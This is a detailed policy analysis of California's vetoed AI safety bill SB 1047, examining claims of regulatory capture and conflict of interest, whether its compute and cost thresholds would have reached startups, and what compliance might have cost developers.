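# Regulatory capture and conflict-of-interest charges against California's SB 1047

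## SB 1047 and the charges made against it

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill that would have placed safety duties on the companies that train the most expensive AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat, introduced it on February 7, 2024. The legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

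Most of the dispute over SB 1047 was about how dangerous AI is and how heavy the rules would be, but part of it was about money. Venture investors and free-market analysts said that the bill would shield large AI companies from smaller rivals and send business to firms that sell audits and safety tests, and that some of its promoters had a private stake in its passage. Whether these charges of regulatory capture and conflict of interest hold depends a good deal on the bill's wording, which changed several times.

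### What the enrolled bill required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the final text sent to the governor, applied to "covered models". These were, broadly, models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million, along with some expensive modifications of them. The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The term also covered harm on the same scale from a model acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a crime if a person did it, and other harms of comparable severity. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

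If Newsom had signed SB 1047, a developer would have had to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by well-resourced attackers, before training began. It would also have needed the ability to promptly shut down the training run, the model, and any copies or modified versions under its control, but not copies that outsiders had downloaded. Also before training, it would have had to write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test the model, what safeguards it would use, and when it would order a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to tell whether it had followed the protocol. The developer would have had to publish a redacted copy, show the full one to the state Attorney General on request, and put senior staff in charge of compliance.

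The bill required the developer, before release, to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It barred release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. "Reasonable care" is the standard in negligence law, and the bill listed considerations for judging it. One was whether the developer's protocol was worse than, similar to or better than those of developers of comparably powerful models. The leading labs' practices would therefore have helped set the standard for every developer above the threshold, which modestly supports the capture charge.

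After releasing a covered model, a developer would have had to send the Attorney General an annual statement of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior, report safety incidents within 72 hours of learning of them, and, from January 2026, hire an outside auditor each year. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers, required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and set out plans for a public cluster called CalCompute, which the legislature would still have had to fund.

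The bill gave enforcement to the Attorney General, who could sue for damages and court orders. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the civil penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30 percent for a later violation. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would approve regulations, drafted by the state's Government Operations Agency, to update the computing thresholds and set rules for auditors, but it could not bring cases.

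SB 1047 guarded against the most direct form of capture by barring board members from holding a financial interest in any entity the board regulated. Yet one of the nine seats was for a member of the AI industry, which was hard to reconcile with that ban. The seat would probably have gone to someone from a company too small for the bill to cover, or to someone who had left a large company and sold their shares.

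### The sponsors and the course of the bill

In California, the legislator who carries a bill is its author, and a sponsor is an outside group that proposes the bill or helps write it. SB 1047 had three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, linked to a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI; Encode Justice, a youth movement for what it calls safe and equitable AI; and Economic Security California Action, an economic-policy advocacy group.

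A bill's sponsors can shape its clauses. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis from June of that year, explains the purpose of one exemption "according to the author and sponsors". A sponsor's private stake therefore matters more than that of a group that only signs a letter of support. This gives weight to the later charge about Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who owned part of an AI safety startup called Gray Swan.

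The bill the sponsors first backed was considerably harsher than the one Newsom vetoed. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff summary, *SB 1047* (2024), the version before the committee on April 2 made developers decide before training whether they could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities in a model, and certify the answer under penalty of perjury. It also created a state office, the Frontier Model Division, to review those certifications and issue standards. The Senate passed the bill on May 21 by 32 votes to 1.

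The Assembly committee amended the bill in June, giving the Division the power to accredit auditors and adjust the computing thresholds. Committee staff acknowledged that the Division could now decide both whom the bill covered and how strictly to enforce it. They proposed the board, which had five members at that stage, as a check on the Division. This did not satisfy opponents. In July, *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) quoted Daniel Jeffries, chief executive of the startup Kentaurus AI, who doubted that anyone wanted "a small unelected board implementing vague safety standards on a whim". He also objected to the perjury clause.

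On August 15 Wiener amended the bill again, in response to advice from industry. He removed the Frontier Model Division and the perjury penalty, and replaced "reasonable assurance", which critics read as a demand for something close to a guarantee, with "reasonable care".

| | June 2024 draft | Enrolled bill, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for developers | Reasonable assurance against unreasonable risk | Reasonable care |
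| Yearly filing | Certification to the Frontier Model Division | Signed statement to the Attorney General, no perjury clause |
| Who could move the computing thresholds | Frontier Model Division | Government Operations Agency, with the board's approval |
| Board of Frontier Models | Five members, directing the Division | Nine members, approving regulations |

The Assembly passed the amended bill 48 to 16 on August 28. The Senate had to vote again because of the changes, and passed it 30 to 9 on August 29. In his veto, Newsom objected that the bill selected models by size and ignored whether they were used in high-risk settings. He argued that smaller models might be just as dangerous and that the bill might give the public a false sense of security.

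Jeffries's complaint about perjury was accurate when he made it but no longer applied by the time the bill reached the governor. The amendments also partly addressed the fear of a captured agency. The Division would have set thresholds, accredited auditors, reviewed filings and been funded by fees from the companies it oversaw, making it an attractive target for industry capture. The enrolled bill dropped several of these functions and split the rest among the Attorney General, an existing agency and a board. This lowered the risk but did not remove it, because the agency could still have raised or lowered the computing threshold each year after hearing from industry, among others.

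### Capture, bootleggers and Baptists

Regulatory capture occurs when a rule or regulator comes to serve the firms or groups it governs, at the expense of their competitors or the public. Economists usually trace the idea to George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), although he never used the phrase there, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for" their benefit.

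Stigler argued that a barrier to entry is worth more to an industry's existing firms than cash from the state, because cash attracts new firms that take a share of it. He therefore expected every industry with enough political power to seek control over entry. His example was the Civil Aeronautics Board, the federal agency that licensed airlines, which had not allowed a single new trunk carrier since its creation in 1938.

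This picture underlies the charge that SB 1047 would have protected big AI labs, but Stigler's paper fits the charge imperfectly. He allowed that regulation could be "thrust upon" an industry, as with heavy taxes on whiskey, though he considered such cases exceptional. He also found that small firms often do better under regulation than their size would predict, because their political influence is out of proportion to their output. The 1959 oil import program gave the smallest refineries quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest 3.8 percent. A bill whose duties begin only above a $100 million training cost looks more like those quotas than like the airline board. The parallel is loose, since Stigler had industries with many firms in mind and very few companies train models at that cost.

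Economists have also qualified Stigler's thesis. An anniversary essay in ProMarket, an economics publication, lists his most famous line first among the article's weaknesses because it overclaims. The economist Sam Peltzman, as summarised by the blog Conversable Economist (2022), accepts the broad insight but adds that a rule can improve health or safety and still hurt competition. For example, drug companies must prove to the Food and Drug Administration that a new drug is safe and effective, and large established firms bear that cost far more easily than small innovators do. This effect is called entrenchment. It occurs when a rule makes it harder for new firms to challenge established ones, whether or not anyone intended it.

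The other idea that critics of SB 1047 relied on came from the economist Bruce Yandle. As a government economist in the 1970s, he reviewed proposed regulations and expected to teach regulators about costs. To his surprise, industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules, and some were afraid that he would succeed in getting rid of them. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), published when he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, he argued that rules often survive because two very different groups support them. Baptists back laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they think drinking is wrong, and this gives the laws a public justification. Bootleggers back the same laws because they profit when their competition is shut down.

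In Yandle's theory, the two groups need not conspire, and the Baptists can be sincere and even right. He thought such coalitions did best where there was genuine public concern, as there was about alcohol. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), he described the theory as "perhaps novel but crude", but he later applied it to AI regulation in an article for the magazine Reason.

Marc Andreessen, a cofounder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in technology startups, made the capture argument about AI regulation eight months before Wiener introduced the bill. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had urged Congress to regulate AI, which made many people suspicious. *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023), published on June 6, divided supporters of AI regulation into Baptists, who sincerely feared that AI would destroy humanity,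 and bootleggers. The bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a cartel of "government-blessed AI vendors", protected from startups and from open-source competitors (developers who publish their models for anyone to use). Andreessen cited as a precedent the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 banking reform, which he said the big banks had co-opted, ending up much larger than before. By July he was publicly making the argument against large AI companies, as *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the ‘big companies’ that want to regulate* (Confino, 2023) reported.

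In Yandle's version, the bootlegger profits from the rule. Andreessen also counted anyone who draws a salary or a grant to warn about AI, and he named AI safety experts, AI ethicists, and AI risk researchers. This accusation differs from the one about chief executives, because a researcher on a grant gains nothing from a cartel of AI vendors. She might gain attention, funding, or customers if she also sells safety services. Both accusations were made in the fight over SB 1047, sometimes together, and a16z has since extended the argument to advocacy groups in general. In a policy essay, a16z divides these groups into idealists and opportunists and says that their work often helps to "entrench the incumbents already in power".

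### Intent, stake and effect

By the summer of 2024 the worry about SB 1047 was, in Goldman's summary, that regulation would advance the interests of a select few developers at the expense of wider competition or the public. This could mean at least three things: that someone intended to profit from the bill; that someone stood to profit from it, whatever their reasons for supporting it; or that it would entrench large firms even if nobody wanted that or had a stake in it. Andreessen's essay makes all three kinds of charge within a few paragraphs: his bootleggers are "manipulative and venal", they "stand to financially profit", and their efforts result in insulation from competition.

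Dodd-Frank shows why a law's effect on competition should be considered separately from the motives behind it. Andreessen and Peltzman agree that the law hurt competition. Andreessen says the big banks took it over. Peltzman argues that it imposed high fixed costs and many small banks left the business, which could happen without a plot. If Peltzman is right, proving that the law hurt competition would not reveal anyone's motives.

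Intent is the hardest of the three to prove. The useful evidence is conduct, including who proposed a clause, who fought to keep it when others wanted it out, what people wrote to each other in private, and whether someone with a stake disclosed it or sold it. Public statements provide almost no evidence of intent, because a person seeking private gain would also claim to be acting in the public interest.

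A person stood to profit from SB 1047 if they had a financial interest, such as shares in a company, and some provision of the bill was likely to raise its value. Records can often settle this. Conflict of interest belongs under the same question, since the term means a private stake that could influence, or appear to influence, someone's work on a public matter. A person can have a conflict of interest, disclose it and still behave properly.

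Andreessen's looser test, under which a salary or a grant is enough, covers too many people to be very useful. It covers him too, since his firm invests in the kind of startup he wanted to protect from regulation. Hendrycks made the opposite charge in 2024, telling Bloomberg that venture capitalists would probably oppose the bill "irrespective of its content". Neither charge bears on whether the bill was good. Andreessen conceded in his essay that it is not enough to identify the actors and impugn their motives, and that one has to consider the arguments on their merits.

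The bill's effect on competition can be judged with little regard to motives, by looking at whom the text covered, what compliance would have cost a small developer compared with a large one, and what happened under similar rules elsewhere. Stigler's study of truck regulation is a good model. In the early 1930s all 48 American states limited the weight of trucks, which were taking business from the railroads. Stigler compared the limits and found that they were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where the roads were better, and where railroads hauled freight over long distances, a trade in which trucks were weaker rivals. These three factors explained about half the variation in the limits on four-wheel trucks. He did not need to know what any legislator was thinking, although in a few places the purpose was obvious. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served a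 single railroad station but only 7,000 if it served two or more, and so competed with the trains.

Nobody can run that test on SB 1047, because it never took effect. The available evidence is the enrolled text, experience with later laws built on similar lines, and the lobbying record, which needs careful interpretation. If a large lab lobbied against the bill, its managers probably did not expect the bill to benefit the company. That is much weaker evidence about the effect on startups, since a rule can be costly for a big firm and even costlier for a small one.

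## Would the bill have covered startups?

SB 1047 would have covered a startup that trained a very large model from scratch, or that did a great deal of further training on a very large model from another company. The bill's criteria applied only to the model, so the company's age, headcount and revenue made no difference. The investors who opposed the bill said that it would cover startups, and Wiener said that it would not. Both sides overstated their case, and the investors did so more than Wiener.

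### The investors' letters and Wiener's reply

Y Combinator, the startup incubator that backed Airbnb, Dropbox and DoorDash, came out against the bill on June 21, 2024, with a letter signed by more than 140 AI founders. According to Politico's *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024), about half of the startups Y Combinator supported were by then related to AI. The founders told the chairs of the Assembly's judiciary and privacy committees that the bill could "undermine competition". Luther Lowe, the incubator's head of public policy, called them the voice of "Little Tech" and said the letter came together in less than 48 hours.

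ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* reported that the signatories included firms working in healthcare and finance. They objected to making developers liable when other people misuse their models, and to a shutdown requirement that they thought could amount to a ban on open-source AI. They also expected companies to leave California. They thought the bill's fixed computing threshold for coverage would soon be out of date, and that its terms were so vague that a court could apply it to ordinary software, such as Google's search algorithm or a social network's recommendation system.

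Wiener (2024) answered Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz on July 1 in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. He said that the bill applied to models costing more than $100 million to train, "i.e., only large labs, not startups", and that he had added the $100 million requirement to avoid covering startups by accident. He also said that no publicly released model had yet used 10^26 operations.

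The bill defined artificial intelligence loosely enough to include search algorithms and recommendation systems, so the founders had some reason to worry about the wording. But to apply the bill to such a system, a court would also have had to find that someone trained it with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and a judge would have had little room to interpret either number.

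Wiener's letter was less careful about startups. He wrote flatly that they "aren't covered by the bill", but elsewhere in it he acknowledged that a developer could also incur duties by using "massive amounts of compute" to fine-tune a model. The version of the bill current that summer did not apply the $100 million threshold, or any other dollar threshold, to fine-tuning.

Andreessen Horowitz (2024) seized on this in its reply of August 2. The firm made four arguments about coverage:

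- Even early-stage AI startups routinely spend more than $100 million on training.
- The bill applied to fine-tuning whatever it cost.
- There was no threshold at all for "covered model derivatives", so anybody who modified a covered model would be subject to the law.
- The computing power used in training was growing so fast that the thresholds would soon take in a large number of startups.

### Spending $100 million on one model

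The firm based its claim about training costs on fundraising, writing that many AI startups, including several of its own, had received well over $100 million from investors to pay for training. But the bill's $100 million threshold applied to the cost of training a single model. Suppose a startup raises $300 million, spends $60 million on computing power for one model and $80 million for its successor, and pays staff with the rest. SB 1047 would have covered neither model, even though the startup had raised three times the threshold.

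The bill also counted fewer costs toward the $100 million than a startup would in its own accounts. Anjney Midha, a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, had complained in June that nobody knew which costs counted. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, Midha (2024) asked whether they included buying data, researchers' salaries, earlier training runs, human feedback, or the cost of a base model trained by someone else.

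The bill's cost threshold counted only the computing power used to train the model, at the average market price of cloud computing when training began, as the developer reasonably assessed it, so salaries and data did not count. A separate rule covered fine-tuning someone else's model. The bill was less clear about earlier training runs. A developer could reasonably have left out an abandoned experiment, but perhaps not a run whose results went into the final model.

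Using market prices could have hurt a startup that got free or discounted computing power from a cloud company. The bill would still have counted that power at the average price, so the startup could have crossed $100 million without spending that much. It would still have needed a partner willing to provide computing power on that scale.

The answer also depends on what counts as a startup. The firm's letter cites an article about how OpenAI could lose $5 billion in 2024 as evidence that even well-funded AI startups spend most of their money on computing power. If OpenAI is a startup, SB 1047 would certainly have covered startups, but OpenAI is also one of the large companies that critics said the bill would protect.

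### The growth argument

Andreessen Horowitz counted three existing models above 3×10^25 operations: Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and, on outside estimates, OpenAI's GPT-4. Sixteen months earlier there had been none. Citing Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, the firm said the computing power used to train models was growing 4.1-fold a year. It predicted that the number of covered models would at least triple within the year.

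This count used the wrong threshold. The bill's threshold of 3×10^25 operations applied to fine-tuning a model that was already covered. Google, Meta and OpenAI had trained their models from scratch, so the threshold for them was 10^26. According to Wiener, no released model had reached 10^26, so there was not yet a released covered model for a startup to fine-tune.

The firm's numbers do show that the largest models were closer to the bill's threshold than legislators had been told. In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated that the most advanced models used roughly a tenth of the computing power needed to be covered. A model just above 3×10^25 operations used about a third. At 4.1-fold growth a year, computing power takes about 20 months to grow tenfold but only about 10 months to grow from 3×10^25 to 10^26 operations. So the firm was right that the bill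 would begin to cover models soon, but it gave no good reason to think that those models would belong to small companies.

To make that case, the firm compared the bill to American export controls of the 1990s, which restricted sales of "supercomputers" less powerful than a modern phone. The comparison is a good argument against a threshold set only in operations, which SB 1047 originally had. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), the bill later gained a cost test because falling computing prices would eventually let smaller companies afford 10^26 operations.

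A model is covered only if it uses more than 10^26 operations and those operations cost more than $100 million. At $1 for every 10^18 operations, 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million, so a model passes both tests at the same size. If the price falls to 50 cents, 10^26 operations cost $50 million, and the bill does not apply until the model has used more than 2×10^26. Cheaper computing therefore raises the threshold. With a fixed dollar floor, this is a reason why startups would not be covered, although Andreessen Horowitz cited Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years with little rise in cost, as a reason why they inevitably would be.

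In his version of the argument, Midha said the threshold would "quickly expand to cover many more models" because improving algorithms would soon let models trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations match the abilities of one trained with 10^26. But a model trained with fewer operations would fall below the threshold, so the bill would not have covered it. Midha's point is a decent argument that the bill would miss dangerous models, which is close to what Newsom wrote in his veto, but it doesn't show that the bill would burden startups.

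### Fine-tuning someone else's model

The investors' best point was about fine-tuning. In the June version, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations became the developer of a new covered model, and there was no minimum cost. Andreessen Horowitz's August letter was therefore literally correct that the bill applied to fine-tuning "regardless of training costs", but this was misleading because the threshold in operations was a cost threshold in practice. At $1 for 10^18 operations, 3×10^25 operations cost $30 million, and few startups would spend that much on adapting another company's model. The letter gives the 3×10^25 figure a paragraph later.

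Startups were at risk because the Frontier Model Division, the state office in earlier versions of the bill, could have changed that figure from 2027. No dollar floor would have limited how low it could go.

The Assembly committee's analysis gave the Division a reason to lower the fine-tuning threshold. Citing leaked and possibly unreliable specifications, the committee noted that OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes). It also noted that OpenAI said fine-tuning began to change its models' behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is a ratio of 65 million to one. The committee doubted that an original developer could guarantee a model's safety through fine-tuning that used nearly a third of the original computing power. If the Division had agreed, it might have cut the threshold sharply, which would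 have passed responsibility to much smaller companies.

Andreessen Horowitz also wrongly complained that the Division would face no "requirements or guardrails" when it moved the thresholds. The June amendments required it to follow technological developments, the scientific literature and accepted standards, and to target the models posing the greatest risk. For fine-tuning, though, those are fairly loose limits, and a startup would have had good reason to want a numerical one.

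Wiener added a spending threshold two weeks later. Anyone who spent less than $10 million on computing power to fine-tune a covered model would not be a developer and would have no obligations, and no agency could change the figure, according to *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Nathan Calvin wrote the overview for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, where he was senior policy counsel.

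The amendment also addressed a problem specific to open-source models, which several parties may already have modified. A startup would count as a developer only if it did the whole threshold amount of fine-tuning itself, so adding a small run to a model on which others had already spent millions would not make it one.

### The derivative clause

The claim that "derivatives" had no threshold was the most alarming of the four, since every startup that builds on a large model modifies it somehow, but it was wrong from the start. Derivatives included unmodified copies of a covered model, copies with changes other than fine-tuning and, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's (2024) July summary of the bill, copies fine-tuned with less than 3×10^25 operations. Some of these had no minimum, but the bill's duties fell on "developers", defined as anyone who performed the initial training of a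 covered model or fine-tuned one above the threshold. Brookings said that Andreessen Horowitz had misconstrued this definition, and the June text supports that reading.

The derivative category worked almost in the opposite way from how the firm described it. If a startup made a small change to a large lab's model, the lab still had to take reasonable care that the resulting derivative did not cause a catastrophe, so a broad definition of derivatives burdened the lab.

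The enrolled bill has a strange definition of derivatives in section 22602(f). Wiener's amendments added the $10 million figure to the definition of a covered model and put the same phrase in the clause on derivatives. Under that clause, a fine-tuned copy is a derivative if the fine-tuning used no more than 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this makes the original developer responsible for a copy that someone fine-tuned for $11 million but not for one fine-tuned for $11,000.

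This is hard to reconcile with the bill's purpose, because cheap fine-tuning is a well-known way to remove a model's safeguards. Brookings put the cost at less than $2.50 for the leading open models of 2024. Calvin's overview presents the floor only as protection for people who fine-tune and does not mention releasing the original developers from anything, so the result was probably a drafting mistake. The provision also confused the legal blog Inside Global Tech, which described fine-tuned derivatives as copies that had received "at least" 3×10^25 operations, when the enrolled text says "not exceeding".

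The gap would probably have mattered less than it looks. The original developer would still have had to describe how its testing covered later modifications, which the bill defined to include fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards. The developer also could not have released a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model itself would materially enable a critical harm. A court could also have relied on the bill's instruction to construe it liberally. The court's decision would have affected the large lab, since a person who spends $11,000 on fine-tuning is not a developer under any reading of the bill.

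### Three startups that fine-tune a covered model

The enrolled rules, before any change in 2027, sort fine-tuning runs as follows.

| Operations used in fine-tuning | Cost of $10 million or less | Cost above $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 3×10^25 | Startup owes nothing; the fine-tuning clause does not make the copy a derivative | Startup owes nothing; the copy is a derivative and the original developer keeps its duties |
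| 3×10^25 or more | Startup owes nothing; the fine-tuning clause does not make the copy a derivative | The copy is a new covered model and the startup is its developer |

A startup that spent $2 million adapting a covered model to read medical records would not have been a developer under the bill and would have had no duties, however many computing operations it used. If it had built the model into an application, the result might still have counted as a derivative, because the definition separately included copies "combined with other software". Any resulting duties would have fallen on the original developer.

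A second startup spends $12 million and uses 2×10^25 operations. It is above the cost floor but below the operations threshold, so it has made a derivative and also has no duties under the bill. The original developer must take reasonable care over derivatives like this one. But the developer does not have to report incidents involving the startup's copy or be able to shut it down, because those duties cover only derivatives the developer controls.

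If a startup spent the same $12 million and got 4×10^25 operations for it, it would become the developer of a new covered model. It would have all the duties Google would have had, from the safety protocol to the yearly audit, with no reduction for a small company. Its first statement of compliance would be due within 30 days of first using or releasing the model. If the company broke the rules and caused harm, the civil penalty could reach $1.2 million for a first violation and $3.6 million for a later one, assuming a court counted only the fine-tuning run. The company would also owe damages.

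The $12 million run with 4×10^25 operations is the case the investors feared, but it requires computing power at 30 cents per 10^18 operations, which is very cheap. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, the price is $1 per 10^18, and the same run would cost $40 million. So when the bill passed, a startup would probably have had to spend well over $10 million on fine-tuning to count as a developer under the bill. The $10 million floor was mainly protection for later years, after prices had fallen.

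The bill could still have affected startups below the threshold. Andreessen Horowitz warned that they could suddenly lose access to a model if the Attorney General had it shut down. The version it criticised listed shutdown and deletion as remedies. The August amendments removed those words but left courts able to issue injunctions, which reduced the risk without eliminating it. Large developers might also have become more reluctant to publish models openly, which would have hurt startups that build on them.

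The bill also had a clause that helped startups, which the investors who complained about coverage did not mention. Section 22606(c) would have voided a contract that shifted a developer's liability under the bill to someone else in exchange for access to its model, so a large lab could not have passed that liability on to its smaller customers.

### The models that crossed the line

The first covered models would have arrived in 2025. Outside analysts estimate that at least three models released that year used more than 10^26 operations: xAI's Grok 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in February, and xAI's Grok 4 in July. All three would almost certainly have met the cost test too, since a model that large falls below the cost threshold only if computing power costs less than $1 per 10^18 operations, and the price would have to be even lower for a larger model.

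A full count for 2026 would be guesswork because developers seldom publish how much computing power they use. Even in 2024, Andreessen Horowitz had to rely on an estimate for GPT-4. As a rough guide, the trend it cited, 4.1-fold growth a year, turns 3×10^25 operations into about 5×10^26 after two years. A model of that size would cost more than $100 million unless the price had dropped below 20 cents for 10^18 operations, so the number of covered models must have grown if the trend roughly held. Google, Anthropic and Meta, which also train frontier models, are the most likely additions to the list of developers.

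Neither OpenAI nor xAI looks much like the healthcare and finance companies that signed Y Combinator's letter. But xAI is an awkward case for Wiener. Elon Musk founded it in 2023, and it released Grok 3 about two years later. It was a startup by age and by its reliance on investors' money, though it had raised billions of dollars, and SB 1047 would have covered its main product. "Only large labs, not startups" was therefore a fair description of the bill's coverage in practice if a startup becomes a large lab when it starts spending like one. Whether the bill's duties would have deterred later startups with similar ambitions is a question about compliance costs and competition.

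### What the state could have changed from 2027

The Government Operations Agency would have reset the computing thresholds every year, starting by January 1, 2027, including both the 10^26 figure and the 3×10^25 figure for fine-tuning. If the agency issued no new figures, the old ones would have stayed in force. It would have had to consider outside comments, the computing power used to build models identified as dangerous, and the thresholds in federal rules. It could not have changed the $100 million and $10 million floors, which would have risen only with inflation. Inside Global Tech read the bill the same way.

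For models trained from scratch, the $100 million cost minimum left the agency little power to reach smaller companies. If computing power cost $1 per 10^18 operations, a model trained with 10^25 operations would cost $10 million. Cutting the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations would therefore have left that model exempt, along with every other model up to 10^26. The cut would have made a difference only if computing power cost more than $1 per 10^18 operations, and even then only for models costing more than $100 million. The agency had more power to exempt models, since raising the threshold to 10^27 would have exempted some that cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

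The agency's power over fine-tuning mattered more to startups, because the $10 million floor was well below what 3×10^25 operations cost at that price. If the agency had lowered the fine-tuning threshold to 10^25 operations, a company spending between $10 million and $30 million could have become a developer. The startup in the example that spent $12 million on 2×10^25 operations would have gone from having no duties under the bill to having all the duties of a developer. So the investors' warning about shifting thresholds was still partly true of the enrolled bill, for a small group of well-funded companies that do a lot of fine-tuning. The startup that spent $2 million would not have been covered whatever the agency did.

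Only the legislature could have lowered the floors, by passing another law. The Assembly committee had raised that possibility in June, in case the cost of 10^26 operations fell below $100 million and models of that size proved dangerous. A founder could reasonably worry that California would one day lower them, but she would have had the same worry without SB 1047.

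## Would the bill have protected large AI labs from competitors?

SB 1047 could have protected large AI labs even if it had never covered a startup. Most startups do not train large models. They pay for access to other companies' models or download them, so they benefit from the lower prices and better models that competition brings. Engine (2024), a nonprofit that lobbies for startups, made this case in a letter to Wiener on August 6. It accepted that the bill would have covered only a handful of developers at the time, but thought the rules would put "regulatory moats" around them and discourage others from building models.

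Critics with little else in common argued that the bill would protect large AI labs from competitors. Midha, of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, called it "blatant regulatory capture". Jake Denton predicted "insurmountable barriers to entry" in the conservative Heritage Foundation's *California's Gift to Big Tech* (2024). In an August 19 letter to Robert Rivas, Speaker of the state Assembly, two California Democrats in Congress, Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, warned of "a significant danger" that the bill would cement the dominance of large AI companies (Lofgren and Eshoo 2024). Midha and Denton wrote in June, about a draft that legislators later changed substantially, but Lofgren and Eshoo had seen the August amendments and welcomed several of them.

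Some critics of the bill thought regulatory capture was a poor argument against it. *California’s AI bill was an avoidable disaster*, from Air Street Press, an investor's publication, accepted that regulatory capture happens but counted the charge among the opponents' "loser arguments".

Critics thought the bill could protect large labs in four ways. Compliance might cost smaller developers proportionately more, a growing company might face a sudden jump in costs when it crossed the bill's threshold, developers might stop publishing their models, and large labs might end up shaping the rules.

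### What compliance would have cost

Midha called the bill a "regressive tax" on AI innovation. The comparison fits fixed compliance costs, because a safety protocol for a $1 billion model does not need ten times as many lawyers as one for a $100 million model. An article in the libertarian magazine Reason similarly predicted that only the largest companies could bear the costs, and that they would spend less on improving products as a result. The article also cited Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, on other proposals before the California legislature, including one that could ban self-checkout in shops. Laws that are manageable individually can be too burdensome together, but that is an argument about state regulation in general more than about SB 1047.

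Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what SB 1047 would have cost a developer. The nearest figures are for a rule proposed by the federal Bureau of Industry and Security, which would have required developers of advanced models to report to the government every quarter. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart 2025) reports that the Bureau expected this to take 5,000 hours a year in total across no more than 15 companies, an average of at least 333 hours each. Three business groups told the Bureau that this was much too low. The chief executive of a company that helps shops accept cryptocurrency put the cost at between $570,000 and $815,500 a year per company.

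Rinehart, who works at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, also asked three chatbots to estimate the hours, and their answers for the first year ranged from 280 to 1,140. None of this is strong evidence, but official estimates are often little better. Rinehart cites a federal review of 200 paperwork estimates that found one too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

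SB 1047 would have required much more than quarterly reports, including dangerous-capability tests, a yearly audit and security against well-resourced hackers. For illustration, the table assumes that complying would have cost a developer $5 million a year, about six times the highest estimate for the federal rule, or $20 million in a bad case. It compares these figures with the cost of the computing power for one training run, and also shows the most the Attorney General could have won in civil penalties.

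| Cost to the developer | Share of a $100 million run | Share of a $1 billion run |
|---|---|---|
| Federal reporting rule, highest estimate ($815,500 a year) | 0.8% | 0.08% |
| Illustrative compliance cost, $5 million a year | 5% | 0.5% |
| Illustrative compliance cost, $20 million a year | 20% | 2% |
| Maximum penalty, first violation | 10% ($10 million) | 10% ($100 million) |
| Maximum penalty, later violation | 30% ($30 million) | 30% ($300 million) |

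The compliance cost is ten times as heavy a burden for the smaller developer. The bill tied penalties to the cost of training, so a large lab could not have easily absorbed penalties that would have ruined a smaller rival. But this does little to offset the compliance costs, since a careful company would have paid those every year and probably never paid a penalty.

The Attorney General could also have sued for damages, and those damages did not scale with the developer's size. Damages of $500 million would be five times the smaller developer's training cost and half the larger one's. But the smaller firm would go bankrupt long before paying that much, so it would have less to lose than the table's logic implies.

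The compliance rows overstate the gap between the two developers because they are calculated as if costs did not grow with size. A lab with several covered models would have had to assess each one, and a more capable model probably takes longer to test. The rows also leave out everything a developer spends besides computing power. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated that the staff for models such as GPT-4 and Gemini cost tens of millions of dollars, about as much as the chips.

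Rinehart points out that compliance work can cost small companies more because they often have to hire outside specialists. He found cybersecurity consultants charging $148 an hour, while an official assessment of California's privacy rules assumed $56.40 an hour for in-house work. That difference matters for a shop or a clinic, but a company that can spend $100 million on one training run can afford a compliance officer.

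Even at $5 million a year, compliance would have been a small barrier to newcomers compared with the cost of training. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. They expected the largest runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027, which only the best-funded organisations could afford. On that trend, a company that spends $100 million this year has to spend $240 million next year to keep up. The extra $140 million is 28 times the illustrative compliance cost.

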